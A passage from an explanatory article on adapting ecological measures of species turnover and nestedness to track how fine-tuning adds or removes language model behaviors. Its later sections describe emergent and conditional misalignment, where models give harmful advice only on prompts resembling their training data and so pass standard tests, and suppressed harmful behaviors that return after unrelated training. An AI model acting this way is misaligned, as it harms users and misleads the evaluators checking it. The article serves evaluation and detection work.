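| Acquired, and the reference lacks it | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | −0.121 |

The total matches the fall from 0.455 to 0.333. One acquisition therefore narrowed the gap more than two losses did, at least by this method.

The calculation requires all three lists, because the values of *a*, *b* and *c* before and after fine-tuning show only net changes. In the example, the number of shared behaviors rises from 6 to 7 and the number that only the model shows falls from 6 to 4. The same counts would result if the model lost five unshared behaviors and acquired three other unshared ones, while losing two that it shared with the reference and acquiring three from the reference's list. In that case, 13 behaviors would have changed instead of 3.

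Once we have the lists, the calculation is easy to automate. *The R package ecopart* describes software that takes a table for each of two surveys and returns the contributions. To use it on models, we would put the start model and the reference in the first table, and the tuned model and the same reference in the second.

### Are the shares unique?

Another way to divide the change is to apply the losses and gains one after the other and measure how far each moves the gap. If the two losses come first, the gap falls from 10/22 to 8/20, a drop of 0.055, and the acquisition then lowers it to 7/21, a drop of 0.067. If the acquisition comes first, the gap falls from 10/22 to 9/23, a drop of 0.063, and the losses account for the remaining 0.058. The drops add up to the whole change in either order, but the two orders give different shares, and neither gives the same shares as the equation.

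The same difficulty arises wherever several causes interact. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) discusses it for bank forecasts. Updating the inputs in any order accounts for the whole difference between two forecasts, but the amount assigned to each input can differ materially from one order to another. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) notes that theory gives no reason to prefer one order, and that a popular solution is to average over all of them. This average corresponds to the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint payoff by giving each player the average of what they add across every order in which the players could join.

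Averaging the two orders gives 0.056 for losses and 0.065 for gains. Treating the two losses as separate players, which allows three orders, gives the same result to three decimal places.

The equation takes *A* and *B* from the start model, so the shares depend on which model is treated as the start. If the tuned model is the start instead, the change consists of losing one behavior shared with the reference and acquiring two that the reference lacks, and the gap rises by 0.121. The equation then attributes half of this change, 0.061, to the shared behavior and half to the two unshared ones. The shares move from 43% and 57% to 50% and 50%, although the two profiles are the same.

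These differences are small because the change is small. In a larger change, the model drops five unshared behaviors and acquires two of the reference's, and the gap falls from 0.455 to 3/19, or 0.158. The table compares the two cases.

| Method | Two lost, one acquired: losses | Gains | Five lost, two acquired: losses | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The equation | 0.052 | 0.069 | 0.144 | 0.153 |
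| Losses first | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.160 | 0.136 |
| Gains first | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.175 | 0.121 |
| Average of both orders | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.168 | 0.129 |
| The equation, run backwards | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.191 | 0.105 |

In the larger case, the equation attributes more of the change to gains, while every other method attributes more to losses. A statement such as "most of the convergence came from acquired behaviors" could therefore be true under one convention and false under another, even when everyone agrees on what the model does.

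The counts don't have this problem because they come directly from the profiles. The model lost five behaviors and acquired two, whichever formula is used to compute the shares. It makes sense to report the four counts first, and to name the convention if shares follow. If a single pair of shares is necessary, the average over both orders seems preferable to the equation because it doesn't depend on which model comes first.

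Developers who save copies of a model during training can reduce the ambiguity by applying the equation to each interval between copies and adding up the results. If only one behavior changes in an interval, all the methods agree, because there is nothing to divide. The shares then follow the order in which the changes happened. However, a behavior that appears, disappears and reappears counts three times, so the totals depend on the path that training took as well as where it ended.

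### Losses and gains that cancel

The equation is most useful when the gap barely changes. If the model in the running example loses one behavior it shared with the reference and acquires another on the reference's list, the gap stays at 0.455 because the loss contributes +0.066 and the acquisition −0.066. If the reference is a harmful model, the fine-tuned model might have stopped following formatting instructions and started encouraging users to hurt themselves.

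Legendre's split would also flag this case, since the model has losses of 1/24 and gains of 1/24 (0.042 each) compared with its own earlier behavior. But the split can't show that both changes involve behaviors on the reference's list.

The effects of losses on the gap can also cancel out. Suppose a model loses 7 of its 12 behaviors, five that the reference lacks and two that the reference shares. The gap rises only from 0.455 to 0.467, because the unshared losses contribute −0.182 and the shared losses +0.194, a net of +0.012. Reporting one total for losses and one for gains would hide most of this cancellation, which is a good reason to report all four kinds of change separately.

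Tatsumi and colleagues found that losses and gains had opposite effects on the variation in tree species within 34 plots of mature forest across Japan. They divided each plot, typically a hectare, into squares ten meters wide and compared the species in the squares over ten years. Because they were comparing many squares at once, they used a different index, the number of species in the whole plot divided by the average number per square, and a version of the equation adapted to it. The variation among squares showed no significant net change (P = 0.142). But losses increased it (P < 0.001), as widespread species disappeared from some squares, and gains reduced it (P = 0.005), as species already in the plot spread.

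These opposite effects are real, but they could arise by chance as trees die in one square and come up in another. In the version of the equation for many sites, a local loss always increases the variation if the species survives elsewhere in the plot, and the spread of a species that is already common always reduces it. The tests compared the contributions with zero, not with what random losses and gains would produce.

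An experiment in eastern Finland is more convincing because it had a control group. Tatsumi, Strengbom and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning the colonization and extinction components of beta diversity across disturbance gradients*, studied 24 forest stands, half of which the researchers burned in 2001. Two years later, plots in the burned stands had an average of 9.6 species of ground vegetation, compared with 12.8 in the unburned stands, but the variation among plots did not differ between the two groups.

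This study used a simpler method than the equation. It compared the plots again using only the species each plot had lost, and then only those it had gained. Both the losses and the gains were more alike from plot to plot in the burned stands than in the unburned ones. The fire had removed similar species across the burned plots, which made the plots differ more, and similar newcomers had then arrived, which made them differ less. By ten years after the treatments, these effects no longer canceled out, and the burned plots had become more alike than the unburned ones.

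As a control, a developer can train a second copy of the start model on ordinary data for the same number of steps, then compare the four counts for the two tuned models. Changes that appear in both are probably effects of further training itself, while changes that appear only in the original tuned model are more likely to come from its fine-tuning data.

### Reading the four kinds of change

Whether a change is welcome depends on the reference. If the reference is a model to avoid, a wider gap can look like progress even when the fine-tuned model has not improved. The gap widens when the model loses a behavior it shared with the reference, but in the running example the shared behaviors are ordinary skills, so losing them only makes the model less capable. The gap also widens when the model acquires a behavior that the reference lacks, which could be an extra safety warning or a kind of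 misconduct that the reference happens not to show.

The equation can't make these distinctions, because it gives every behavior in the same category the same weight. The table lists what each kind of change could mean.

| Change in the model | Gap | If the reference is a model to imitate | If the reference is a model to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses a behavior that the reference lacks | Narrows | It dropped one of its own habits but learned nothing new from the reference | It may have lost a safeguard, such as a refusal, or only a harmless mannerism |
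| Acquires a behavior that the reference has | Narrows | It picked up something from the reference's list, which is usually the aim | It may have picked up a harmful behavior, or an ordinary skill that the reference also has |
| Loses a behavior that it shared with the reference | Widens | It lost something it already had right | It may have shed a harmful behavior, or lost an ordinary skill |
| Acquires a behavior that the reference lacks | Widens | It developed a new habit of its own, which may or may not be useful | It may have gained a new safeguard, or a harmful behavior that the reference doesn't show |

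## Turning model outputs into a profile

Counting lost and acquired behaviors requires a list of behaviors. Some surveys in other fields start with an agreed list. *Analysing the quality of Swiss National Forest Inventory measurements* (Traub and Wüest, 2020) studies one in which field teams choose from a complete list of woody plants. Two teams may disagree about whether a plot contains a wild cherry, but they agree that wild cherry is a species. Language models have no such agreed list, so the tester has to decide, for example, whether "refuses dangerous requests" is one behavior or several.

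The closest equivalent of a species is a yes-or-no question that a judge, either a person or another language model, can answer about a single response, such as whether it declines the request. The behavior's rate is the share of responses that get a yes.

### Drawing up the list

One approach is to use a fixed rubric, a set of questions written in advance. Domingues and colleagues, for example, used one covering eight undesirable behaviors. The same questions are applied to the start model, the tuned model and the reference, but the rubric covers only the behaviors its writer thought to ask about.

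Software can instead compare two models' answers and describe the differences, which researchers call model diffing. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two such methods on 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model notes how each pair of answers differs, and the software groups similar notes and summarizes each group in a sentence of the form "Model A does X more". The second method passes both sets of answers through another model and uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks that model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. It then picks the features that are active more often for one set of answers.

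Both methods found the harmful advice in a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial tips. Only the first also showed that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 68. Neither method worked on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman, because the assumption never appeared in the answers to the test prompts.

Model diffing can't replace the rubric, because it lists only the differences between models, not what they share. It can supply *b* and *c* but not *a*, and calculating the gap requires all three. It makes more sense to use diffing to find candidate behaviors, turn them into rubric questions, and put those questions to all three models.

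### Generating descriptions and checking them

A language model can write a convincing description of a difference that isn't there. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, therefore test each description on answers that played no part in writing it. Their method has four steps:

1. Both models answer the same prompts, which the researchers sort into groups by topic. The largest set has 135 groups, on traits such as narcissism or a desire for power.
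2. For each group, GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each model and describes how they differ.
3. A cheaper model reads the description and one new answer, without knowing which model wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the first model. It does this 80 to 400 times per description.
4. The researchers keep a description only if the ratings separate the two models better than chance, with a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

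AUC measures the separation as the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the first model gets a higher rating than one from the second. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

To check whether the method finds known differences, Pope and colleagues instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as someone interested in acquiring power, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They then looked for the persona using only prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one group of prompts revealed it, and on average 65% of the groups did. The persona opposed to LGBTQ rights was the hardest to find, with only 10% of the groups revealing it, probably because the model did not readily adopt it. This is good evidence that the method finds large differences, but an instruction to play a role probably changes answers more than most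 fine-tuning does.

The researchers also tried three real changes to models. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed the test on two of their prompt sets.

| Change to the model | Personality statements (135 descriptions) | Sentence completions (50 descriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 108 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B, with ten facts edited | 41 | 37 |
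| Llama 2 7B, trained to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 |

The edited model kept bringing up Albanian and Soviet politics, perhaps because one of the edits had made Tirana, Albania's capital, the answer to an unrelated question. On a conventional yes-or-no test of the same personality statements, the probability of agreement had changed by only about 0.015 on average. The zero for the Harry Potter model suggests that the method doesn't produce false differences, although comparing two sets of answers from one unchanged model would be a cleaner check.

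Pope and colleagues note that a description often combines several behaviors and that descriptions from different groups of prompts overlap, so the 108 descriptions should not be counted as 108 behaviors. The count also depends on which model judges the descriptions. For the edited model, an average of 29 descriptions per prompt set passed with a Qwen model as judge, but only 14 with a Gemini model.

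### Loss or gain?

Suppose a model refused dangerous requests before fine-tuning and now complies with them. This change counts as a lost behavior if the list of behaviors includes "refuses", and as an acquired one if it includes "complies" instead.

The wording of a behavior also affects the gap. In the running example, suppose "refuses" is one of the six behaviors that only the start model shows. When the model stops refusing, the gap to the reference falls from 0.455 to 0.429. If the list has "complies" instead, which only the reference shows at first, the same fine-tuning reduces the gap from 0.455 to 0.391, a fall more than twice as large.

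Listing every behavior alongside its opposite doesn't help. If each model always shows exactly one of the two, every change is one loss plus one gain. All lists then have the same length, so turnover accounts for the whole dissimilarity and nestedness is always zero. Including opposites also changes the gap. The start model and the reference show 16 different behaviors between them and disagree on 10, so the gap becomes 10/16, or 0.625. Dropping four behaviors that the reference lacks reduces it to 0.375, while acquiring two that the reference has reduces it only to 0.500, although both routes ended at the same gap on the original list.

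The design of model-comparison software often determines whether it reports lost behaviors, acquired behaviors or both. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning, and lists the tokens whose scores rose most. This works well for finding out what a model learned. For example, a model trained on false facts about cake baking gives "cake" a higher score. But the method lists only increases, so a lost refusal can show up only through whatever became more likely in its place. By contrast, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a comparison prompt to look for both properties that only one model has and properties that only that model lacks.

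A reasonable rule is to choose a default response and list only departures from it as behaviors. If the default is to do what the prompt asks, then refusing and adding a warning are behaviors, but complying is not. A model that stops refusing has lost a behavior, and one that starts urging self-harm in reply to an innocent question has acquired one. The choice of default is a convention, so the tester should make it before seeing the tuned model's answers and report it with the results. If reversing the wording of a few items changes the conclusion from "mostly losses" to "mostly gains", the conclusion depends more on how the list was written than on how the model changed.

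### Splitting and merging

The level of detail also matters, because a single change can be counted more than once if it is described at different levels. In Kempf and colleagues' comparison of two versions of a Gemini model, one method produced the description that the newer version "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The other detected more pipe and hyphen characters, which are used to draw tables in plain text. A careless tester could count the tables, pipes and hyphens as three acquired behaviors.

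Splitting every behavior into the same number of parts is harmless, because *a*, *b* and *c* all grow by the same factor. Barwell, Isaac and Kunin (2015), in *Measuring β‐diversity with species abundance data*, confirmed this in simulations, where duplicating every species left Sørensen dissimilarity unchanged. Uneven splitting causes problems. Suppose one of the behaviors lost by the tuned model that dropped two and acquired one was refusing dangerous requests. If the tester splits it into refusals about weapons, drugs, fraud, hacking and self-harm, the model counts as having lost six behaviors instead of two. The gap falls from 14/26 to 7/21, a drop of 0.205 instead of 0.121.

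Merging items that nearly always appear and disappear together can limit this. Pope and colleagues do something similar when they group descriptions whose ratings rise and fall together across the same answers. The tester should use a collection of other models to decide which items to merge, because merging everything that changed together in the tuned model could hide how broad the change was. In emergent misalignment, many kinds of misbehavior may appear at once, and a tester who merged them all would record a single acquired behavior. It also seems wise to run the analysis with both a coarse and a fine list to see whether the answer changes.

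### What a cutoff does

A model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt, so a list of behaviors also needs a rule for when a behavior counts as present. If the cutoff is a rate of 5%, a rise from 4% to 6% counts as an acquisition, while a rise from 10% to 90% counts as no change.

The choice of cutoff can change which behaviors count as acquired. Kempf and colleagues did not use a cutoff, but one can be applied to their figures. The newer Gemini version used tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. With a cutoff of 5%, the model acquired tables but not mathematical notation, which was already above the cutoff. With 10% it acquired both, and with 15% it acquired neither.

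On 3.4% of prompts, the judge found more harmful advice in the fine-tuned Qwen model than in the original. If that is roughly the tuned model's rate of harmful advice, all three cutoffs would miss the behavior that mattered most. Serious behaviors therefore need a lower cutoff than mannerisms, and the rates should appear next to the list of behaviors.

### Using the rates themselves

Baselga published a version of the partition for quantities in 2013, which avoids cutoffs. It starts from Bray–Curtis dissimilarity, which is the Sørensen formula with amounts in place of counts. Lenormand, Féret and colleagues (2024), in *Coupling in situ and remote sensing data to assess α- and β-diversity*, set out the steps in a study of French plants. For each species, take the smaller of the two amounts, and add these up to get *A*. *B* is the first site's total minus *A*, and *C* is the second site's total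 minus *A*. Then

total dissimilarity = (*B* + *C*) / (2*A* + *B* + *C*)

balanced part = min(*B*, *C*) / (*A* + min(*B*, *C*))

one-sided part = total dissimilarity − balanced part.

The balanced part, where increases in some species match decreases in others, corresponds to turnover. The one-sided part corresponds to nestedness. Baselga, Orme and colleagues (2023) call the two parts "balanced variation in abundance" and "abundance gradients" in their software manual, *Partitioning Beta Diversity into Turnover and Nestedness Components*.

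An invented example has three behaviors.

| Behavior | Rate in start model | Rate in tuned model | Smaller rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Asks a clarifying question | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Volunteers harmful advice | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

So *A* = 0.20, *B* = 0.30 and *C* = 0.20. The total dissimilarity is 0.50/0.90, or 0.556. The balanced part is 0.20/0.40, or 0.500, and the one-sided part is the remaining 0.056. Nearly all the change counts as balanced because the rise in harmful advice offsets two thirds of the fall in refusals.

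Like the version for lists, this partition doesn't show the direction of change. *B* and *C* do, since *B* is the sum of all the decreases and *C* is the sum of all the increases. Dividing each by 0.90, as in Legendre's split, gives 0.333 for decreases and 0.222 for increases.

Rates also don't remove the coding problem. If every behavior is listed with its opposite, the two rates in each pair add up to 1, so any increase in one is matched by an equal decrease in the other. Common behaviors also dominate the total. For example, a polite closing phrase that goes from 50% to 90% of answers counts more than ten times as much as harmful advice that goes from 0% to 3.4%.

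### False change from sampling

Suppose a behavior has a true rate of 1% and counts as present if it appears at least once in 100 responses. The chance of missing it is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. If we test an unchanged model twice this way, each such behavior has a 0.63 × 0.37, or 23%, chance of appearing in the first test but not the second. With 20 such behaviors, the tests will show an average of about 4.6 false losses and as many false gains. The dissimilarity between the model and itself is about 0.37, and most of it looks like turnover.

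Sampling one model more than the other skews the comparison toward losses or gains. If the start model gives 300 responses and the tuned model only 100, the same 20 behaviors produce about 7 false losses and 0.6 false gains. Length limits can have a similar effect. Pope and colleagues cut answers off at 112 tokens, so a warning at the end of a longer answer would be missing. If fine-tuning shortened the answers enough for the warning to fit, it would look like a new behavior.

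Raising the cutoff only moves the problem to behaviors whose true rates are near the new cutoff. With a cutoff of 5% and 100 responses per test, a behavior whose true rate is exactly 5% will switch between present and absent in about half of repeat tests.

Ecologists call such false change pseudo-turnover. Pfeiffer and Mezger (2012), in *Biodiversity Assessment in Incomplete Inventories*, describe it as an obstacle to comparing ant communities in Borneo, which have so many species that surveys find many of them only once. In Barwell and colleagues' simulations, small samples made most measures based on species lists overstate the difference between sites. Measures based on abundance generally did better, but Bray–Curtis did not. With equally small samples from both sites, its error was 0.169, compared with 0.162 for the list-based Sørensen measure. The measure least affected by small samples,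 Morisita, was almost completely insensitive to the replacement of rare species, so it would be poorly suited to finding rare but dangerous behaviors.

Noble, Peres and Gilroy (2024) report a more reassuring result in *Accounting for imperfect detection when estimating species‐area relationships and beta‐diversity*. They simulated 28,350 surveys of patchy forest and found that the observed species alone gave accurate estimates of Sørensen similarity in most circumstances. The estimates were worse when species were hard to detect and visits were few. The errors also varied with patch size, which distorted estimates of how patch size affects similarity. Occupancy models corrected this distortion by using repeat visits to estimate separately whether a species is present and how likely a visit is to find it. More visits improved the estimates from every method.

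### Measuring the same model twice

The simplest safeguard is to repeat the measurement when nothing has changed. The Swiss forest inventory sends a second team to 8% or 9% of its plots, without access to the first team's results. Traub and Wüest used these visits to calculate pseudo-turnover, with a formula identical to Sørensen dissimilarity. It was about 10% to 20%, even though the two teams found nearly the same number of species on average.

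*Species turnover reveals hidden effects of decreasing nitrogen deposition* (Roth, Kohli and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this can matter. In Swiss mountain meadows, 37.7% of species differed between the first survey and the second, about five years later. But when two botanists surveyed the same meadow in the same year, 28.8% differed. A repeat survey alone would therefore produce about three quarters of the apparent change. The comparison rests on only 14 repeat surveys, and subtracting one figure from the other would not give the true change, because a botanist can overlook a species in one survey that really disappears before the next.

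Kaplan had 40 language model versions answer every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers differed by 0.6 percentage points on average, and typically by about 3 points for any one version. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. The classifier that scored the answers accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability.

Other judges are much noisier. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined more than 10,000 judgments by language models and found that repeating a comparison of two answers reversed the verdict 14% of the time on average. Taking the majority of 11 verdicts cut the expected number of wrong outcomes per 100 comparisons from about 14 to 5. Choosing the better of two answers is probably harder than deciding whether an answer contains a refusal, which may partly explain the difference from Kaplan's result.

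Testers need to run each prompt more than once even if they set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that rounding in the computation and unannounced model updates can still change the answers. It also recommends rewording the prompts to check that a result doesn't depend on one phrasing.

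A tester could therefore run the start model twice and the tuned model twice, and count a behavior as lost only if it appears in both of the first two runs and neither of the last two. For the 20 rare behaviors, this reduces the average number of false losses from 4.6 to 1.1. Pooling the same responses into one test of 200 per model would reduce it only to 2.3. But the stricter rule would also miss 60% of real losses among behaviors this rare. A test needs about 300 responses to have a 95% chance of detecting a behavior with a rate of 1%.

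Repeating the test doesn't show whether fine-tuning again on the same data would have the same effect. To check this, Kaplan also fine-tuned two models again with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events in training such as the order of the examples. For both models, the results agreed within their margins of error.

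## Lost behaviors and suppressed behaviors

A small sample can make a rare behavior look absent. But even after thousands of responses, a behavior that no longer appears in the test may still be somewhere in the model. Its absence can mean three things:

- Fine-tuning erased the behavior, and the model would have to learn it again.
- The model retains what supports the behavior but doesn't produce it.
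- The model still produces the behavior, but only in contexts that the test omits.

For example, a model that stops answering in French may no longer know any French. It may process French as well as before but always reply in English. Or it may still reply in French to French prompts, but the test contains only English ones. All three cases produce the same profile, but the French is lost only in the first. In the other two it is suppressed and may come back.

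### Suppression can come long before erasure

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured suppression and erasure separately in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar whose rules they knew completely. Each sequence starts as a single symbol, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of these expands into another pair, and after four levels there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six possible expansions at each level, which work like synonyms because they all stand for the same symbol.

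After a network had learned the grammar, the researchers deleted half of the grammar's rules, leaving three expansions per symbol. They then fine-tuned the network on sequences that used only the remaining rules. The fine-tuning taught the network no new rules and did not explicitly penalize it for using the deleted ones.

The generation test measured how often the network used a deleted rule when writing sequences. The representation test compared the network's internal activity for a sequence before and after one expansion was replaced with a deleted synonym. A similarity close to 1 means the network still treats the two expansions as synonyms.

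Use of the deleted rules fell from about one half to near zero early in fine-tuning. The similarity stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. Between these two changes, the network could still interpret the deleted rules. When they appeared earlier in a sequence, it predicted a permitted ending almost as well as possible.

The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate, *η*, which sets the size of each parameter update. The time to suppression was proportional to 1/*η*, and the time to the loss of representations was proportional to 1/*η*². Tripling the learning rate therefore makes suppression about three times as fast and the loss of representations about nine times as fast.

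Luo and colleagues explain this by how the parameters move. Their training method makes each step roughly *η* in size. If every step goes in the same direction, a parameter travels a distance *d* in *d*/*η* steps. If the steps go back and forth at random, it takes about (*d*/*η*)² steps to get as far, because the distance after *t* steps is only about *η*√*t*. Suppression fits steady movement, because the training data consistently push the network away from the deleted rules. The loss of representations fits random drift, which comes from differences between batches of examples.

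Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers stopped training the network against options to which it already assigned very low probability. The representations decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression was not the cause. In the other, they pulled the parameters back toward their original values during fine-tuning. This delayed or prevented the loss of representations, but the deleted rules disappeared from the output just as quickly.

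Luo and colleagues then trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French, and fine-tuned it on English alone. French largely disappeared from its output well before step 100. The model's internal activity began to lose the distinction between coherent and shuffled French sentences only after about 100 steps. Fine-tuning on French instead gave similar results, as did replacing French with Turkish. In two larger Qwen coding models, fine-tuned to use a single formatting style, the researchers found the same separation between output and internal activity only in limited cases.

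This is good evidence that suppression can come before erasure, but it doesn't establish how long the delay between them lasts in a large model. In the bilingual model, the delay was short enough that an ordinary fine-tuning run could last longer.

### Apparent forgetting in Greek-language models

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, looked for forgetting in much larger models. They fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. The original models almost never reasoned in Greek, even when the question was in Greek. In one test, none of 1,000 reasoning traces (the working that a model writes before its answer) was in Greek. After fine-tuning, about 98% were. The researchers then checked what the models had forgotten and concluded that it was almost nothing.

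All 12 fine-tuned versions did worse on commonsense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 percentage points that looked like a clear loss. But when Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated the same 300 questions and asked for only a letter as the answer, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points. That gain is about five questions, too few to show an improvement. The models still had the knowledge but failed to express it in long answers. The letter-only format can also mislead. On logic questions, it reduced the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

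One version of Alibaba's Qwen, trained to reason only in Greek, still reasoned in English on 99.3% of 1,900 English questions. On Greek questions, it reasoned in English in none of 1,000 cases, even when explicitly instructed to do so. A tester who used only Greek questions would have recorded English reasoning as lost.

The evidence on general ability is weaker. A fine-tuned version of OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B scored 7.3 points below the original on a set of Greek benchmarks and 7.7 points below it on an English set. The researchers then added 2% more training examples, which showed how to finish an answer in the requested format, and the resulting model scored 3.2 points below the original in Greek and 1.0 above it in English.

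Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute most of the first drop to formatting. But these benchmarks score the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, without having it write anything, so a badly formatted answer can't directly lower the score. Chance may also have contributed, since changing only the random seed moved a model's accuracy by 7.7 points on another of their benchmarks.

All these models were also fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. LoRA tends to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning might have erased more.

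### Behaviors that appear only in some contexts

Emergent misalignment is a more worrying example. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three remedies: mixing the harmful training data with ordinary data, training on good conversations afterwards, and adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior seem acceptable. Each remedy could produce a model that passed the standard tests. But when the test prompts resembled the harmful training data, for example by asking for answers in a code-like format, the models misbehaved again. The misbehavior was also broader than anything in the training data.

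The remedies still helped, often eliminating misbehavior on ordinary prompts and making it less frequent on the others. The experiments were also small compared with the training of commercial models. Even so, someone who tested only ordinary prompts would conclude that the misbehavior was lost when it had only become limited to certain contexts.

A profile can show the difference if it lists "gives harmful advice on ordinary prompts" and "gives harmful advice on prompts that resemble the training data" as separate behaviors, because the remedy removes only the first. Choosing the contexts is hard. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who hasn't seen the harmful data is unlikely to guess the cues, and in some of their experiments an instruction with the opposite meaning was enough to bring the behavior back.

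### When a suppressed behavior comes back

If a suppressed behavior returns during later training, a before-and-after comparison will count it as acquired. The behavior can return even when the later training data are unrelated to it.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, observed such a return in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. They fine-tuned the model on invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities and languages, and tested its recall of facts it already knew. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones. It then recovered as the model learned the new facts, although the training data never included the old ones, and later declined slowly.

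They propose that the new facts initially push the model's internal states in a common direction, toward the new answers. This hides the old answers without erasing them. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the common push no longer helps, and training partly reverses it. The slow decline comes from accumulated changes to individual facts.

Old facts do not always come back during further training. They did not when Palit and colleagues used real products and their manufacturers instead of invented people. The researchers suggest that the type of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the common push keeps helping. But most of the old facts returned when they removed a single direction from each change to the model's weights, and removing a random direction of the same size had no such effect. Those facts were therefore still in the model after the further training.

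The effect on the gap can be large. Suppose a start model shares six behaviors with a harmful reference, as in the running example, but two of the six are harmful. Safety training suppresses those two, and the gap rises from 10/22 (0.455) to 12/20 (0.600). A later update on customer-service data brings them back, and the gap falls to 0.455 again. Comparing the model before and after the update makes the two behaviors look newly acquired from the harmful reference. A developer might then search the customer-service data for harmful examples and find none, because the safety training had suppressed the behaviors without erasing them.

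Some evidence of this also comes from deliberate erasure. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines a network small enough for researchers to trace how it stores each concept. Fine-tuning on unrelated material could bring back a concept they had tried to erase, and the weights moved mostly in the opposite direction from the original erasure.

Ecologists have a similar problem with plants whose seeds lie dormant in the soil. *Assessing the extinction risk of the spontaneous flora in urban tree bases* (Louvet, Mantoux and Machon, 2024) used surveys of the wild plants around 1,324 street trees in Paris. Its model assumes that seeds spread only to neighboring trees, so under the model, a species that appears at a tree must have grown from dormant seeds if it was absent from that tree and both neighbors the year before. But a mistaken sighting, or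 a seed from farther away, would look the same. Louvet and colleagues expected even 1% to 2% outside colonization to disturb the estimates, so they added an allowance for such errors.

When a behavior reappears after fine-tuning, the language model may have learned it again from an example that someone overlooked in the new training data. If a search of the data finds no such example, it is more likely that the behavior was suppressed and has returned, although the model could still have newly generalized it from other examples.

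Developers can reduce the confusion by keeping the profiles of all earlier versions and marking a behavior as "returned" if any of those versions showed it. Ideally the record goes back further than the start model, because most start models have already undergone some fine-tuning, and a behavior that looks new may be one that earlier safety training suppressed.

### What recovery tests can establish

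A recovery test is an attempt to bring back a missing behavior or to find what supports it inside the model. The easiest kind uses different prompts. If the behavior appears and the prompt didn't simply supply it, the model can still produce it. Giving the same prompt to a model that never had the behavior helps rule out that the prompt supplied it. Dubiński and colleagues checked that harmless instructions that triggered misbehavior in their fine-tuned models did not do so in the original model.

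A behavior may still be there even if no prompt elicits it. Luo and colleagues gave their network the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, and had it write the rest. The network nearly always used permitted rules, even though it could still interpret the deleted ones.

Much later in fine-tuning, deleted rules became more common again at the point where the two halves joined, because the network could no longer interpret the first half properly. It produced many invalid combinations, some of which matched a deleted rule by chance. A tester who looked only at the rate could have mistaken this sign of erasure for the return of a suppressed behavior.

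Brief retraining is more powerful but harder to interpret, because it can teach the behavior again. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their Qwen model left out the requested answer line on 24.1% of questions after fine-tuning. Rewarding it for correct, complete and properly formatted answers reduced this to 2.5%, while random rewards left it at 22.1%. The non-random rewards clearly caused the improvement, but they directly trained the model to include the answer line, so the result can't show whether it had retained that behavior after fine-tuning.

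Luo and colleagues used a better comparison in their bilingual experiment. After fine-tuning a bilingual model on English alone, they retrained it on both languages and gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen French. After 100 steps of English-only fine-tuning, the bilingual model recovered its French almost immediately, but after 1,000 steps or more it needed nearly as much retraining as the model that had never seen French. Fast relearning is good evidence of suppression if a suitable control learns much more slowly, but few developers of large models have a control that differs only in never having had the behavior.

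A tester can also leave the tested answers out of the retraining data. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes a test, based on earlier work by Deeb and Roger, that retrains a model on paragraphs about an "erased" subject but excludes direct answers to the test questions. If the model can then answer those questions again, it probably still had the knowledge. For a behavior such as refusal, a tester could retrain on refusals about weapons and then test requests about fraud. But a model that had never refused anything might generalize in the same way, so this test also needs a control.

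Slow relearning doesn't prove erasure either. In the artificial grammar, the fine-tuned network still represented the lowest-level rules, but it took longer to relearn them than a new network took to learn them from scratch, because retraining first had to undo the suppression.

Probes avoid retraining the model. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the language of a sentence, from the model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. A failed probe is also inconclusive. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe, the simplest kind, can miss information that a more complex one would find. Changing the model's internals, as Palit and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence of suppression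 because the model itself then produces the missing answers.

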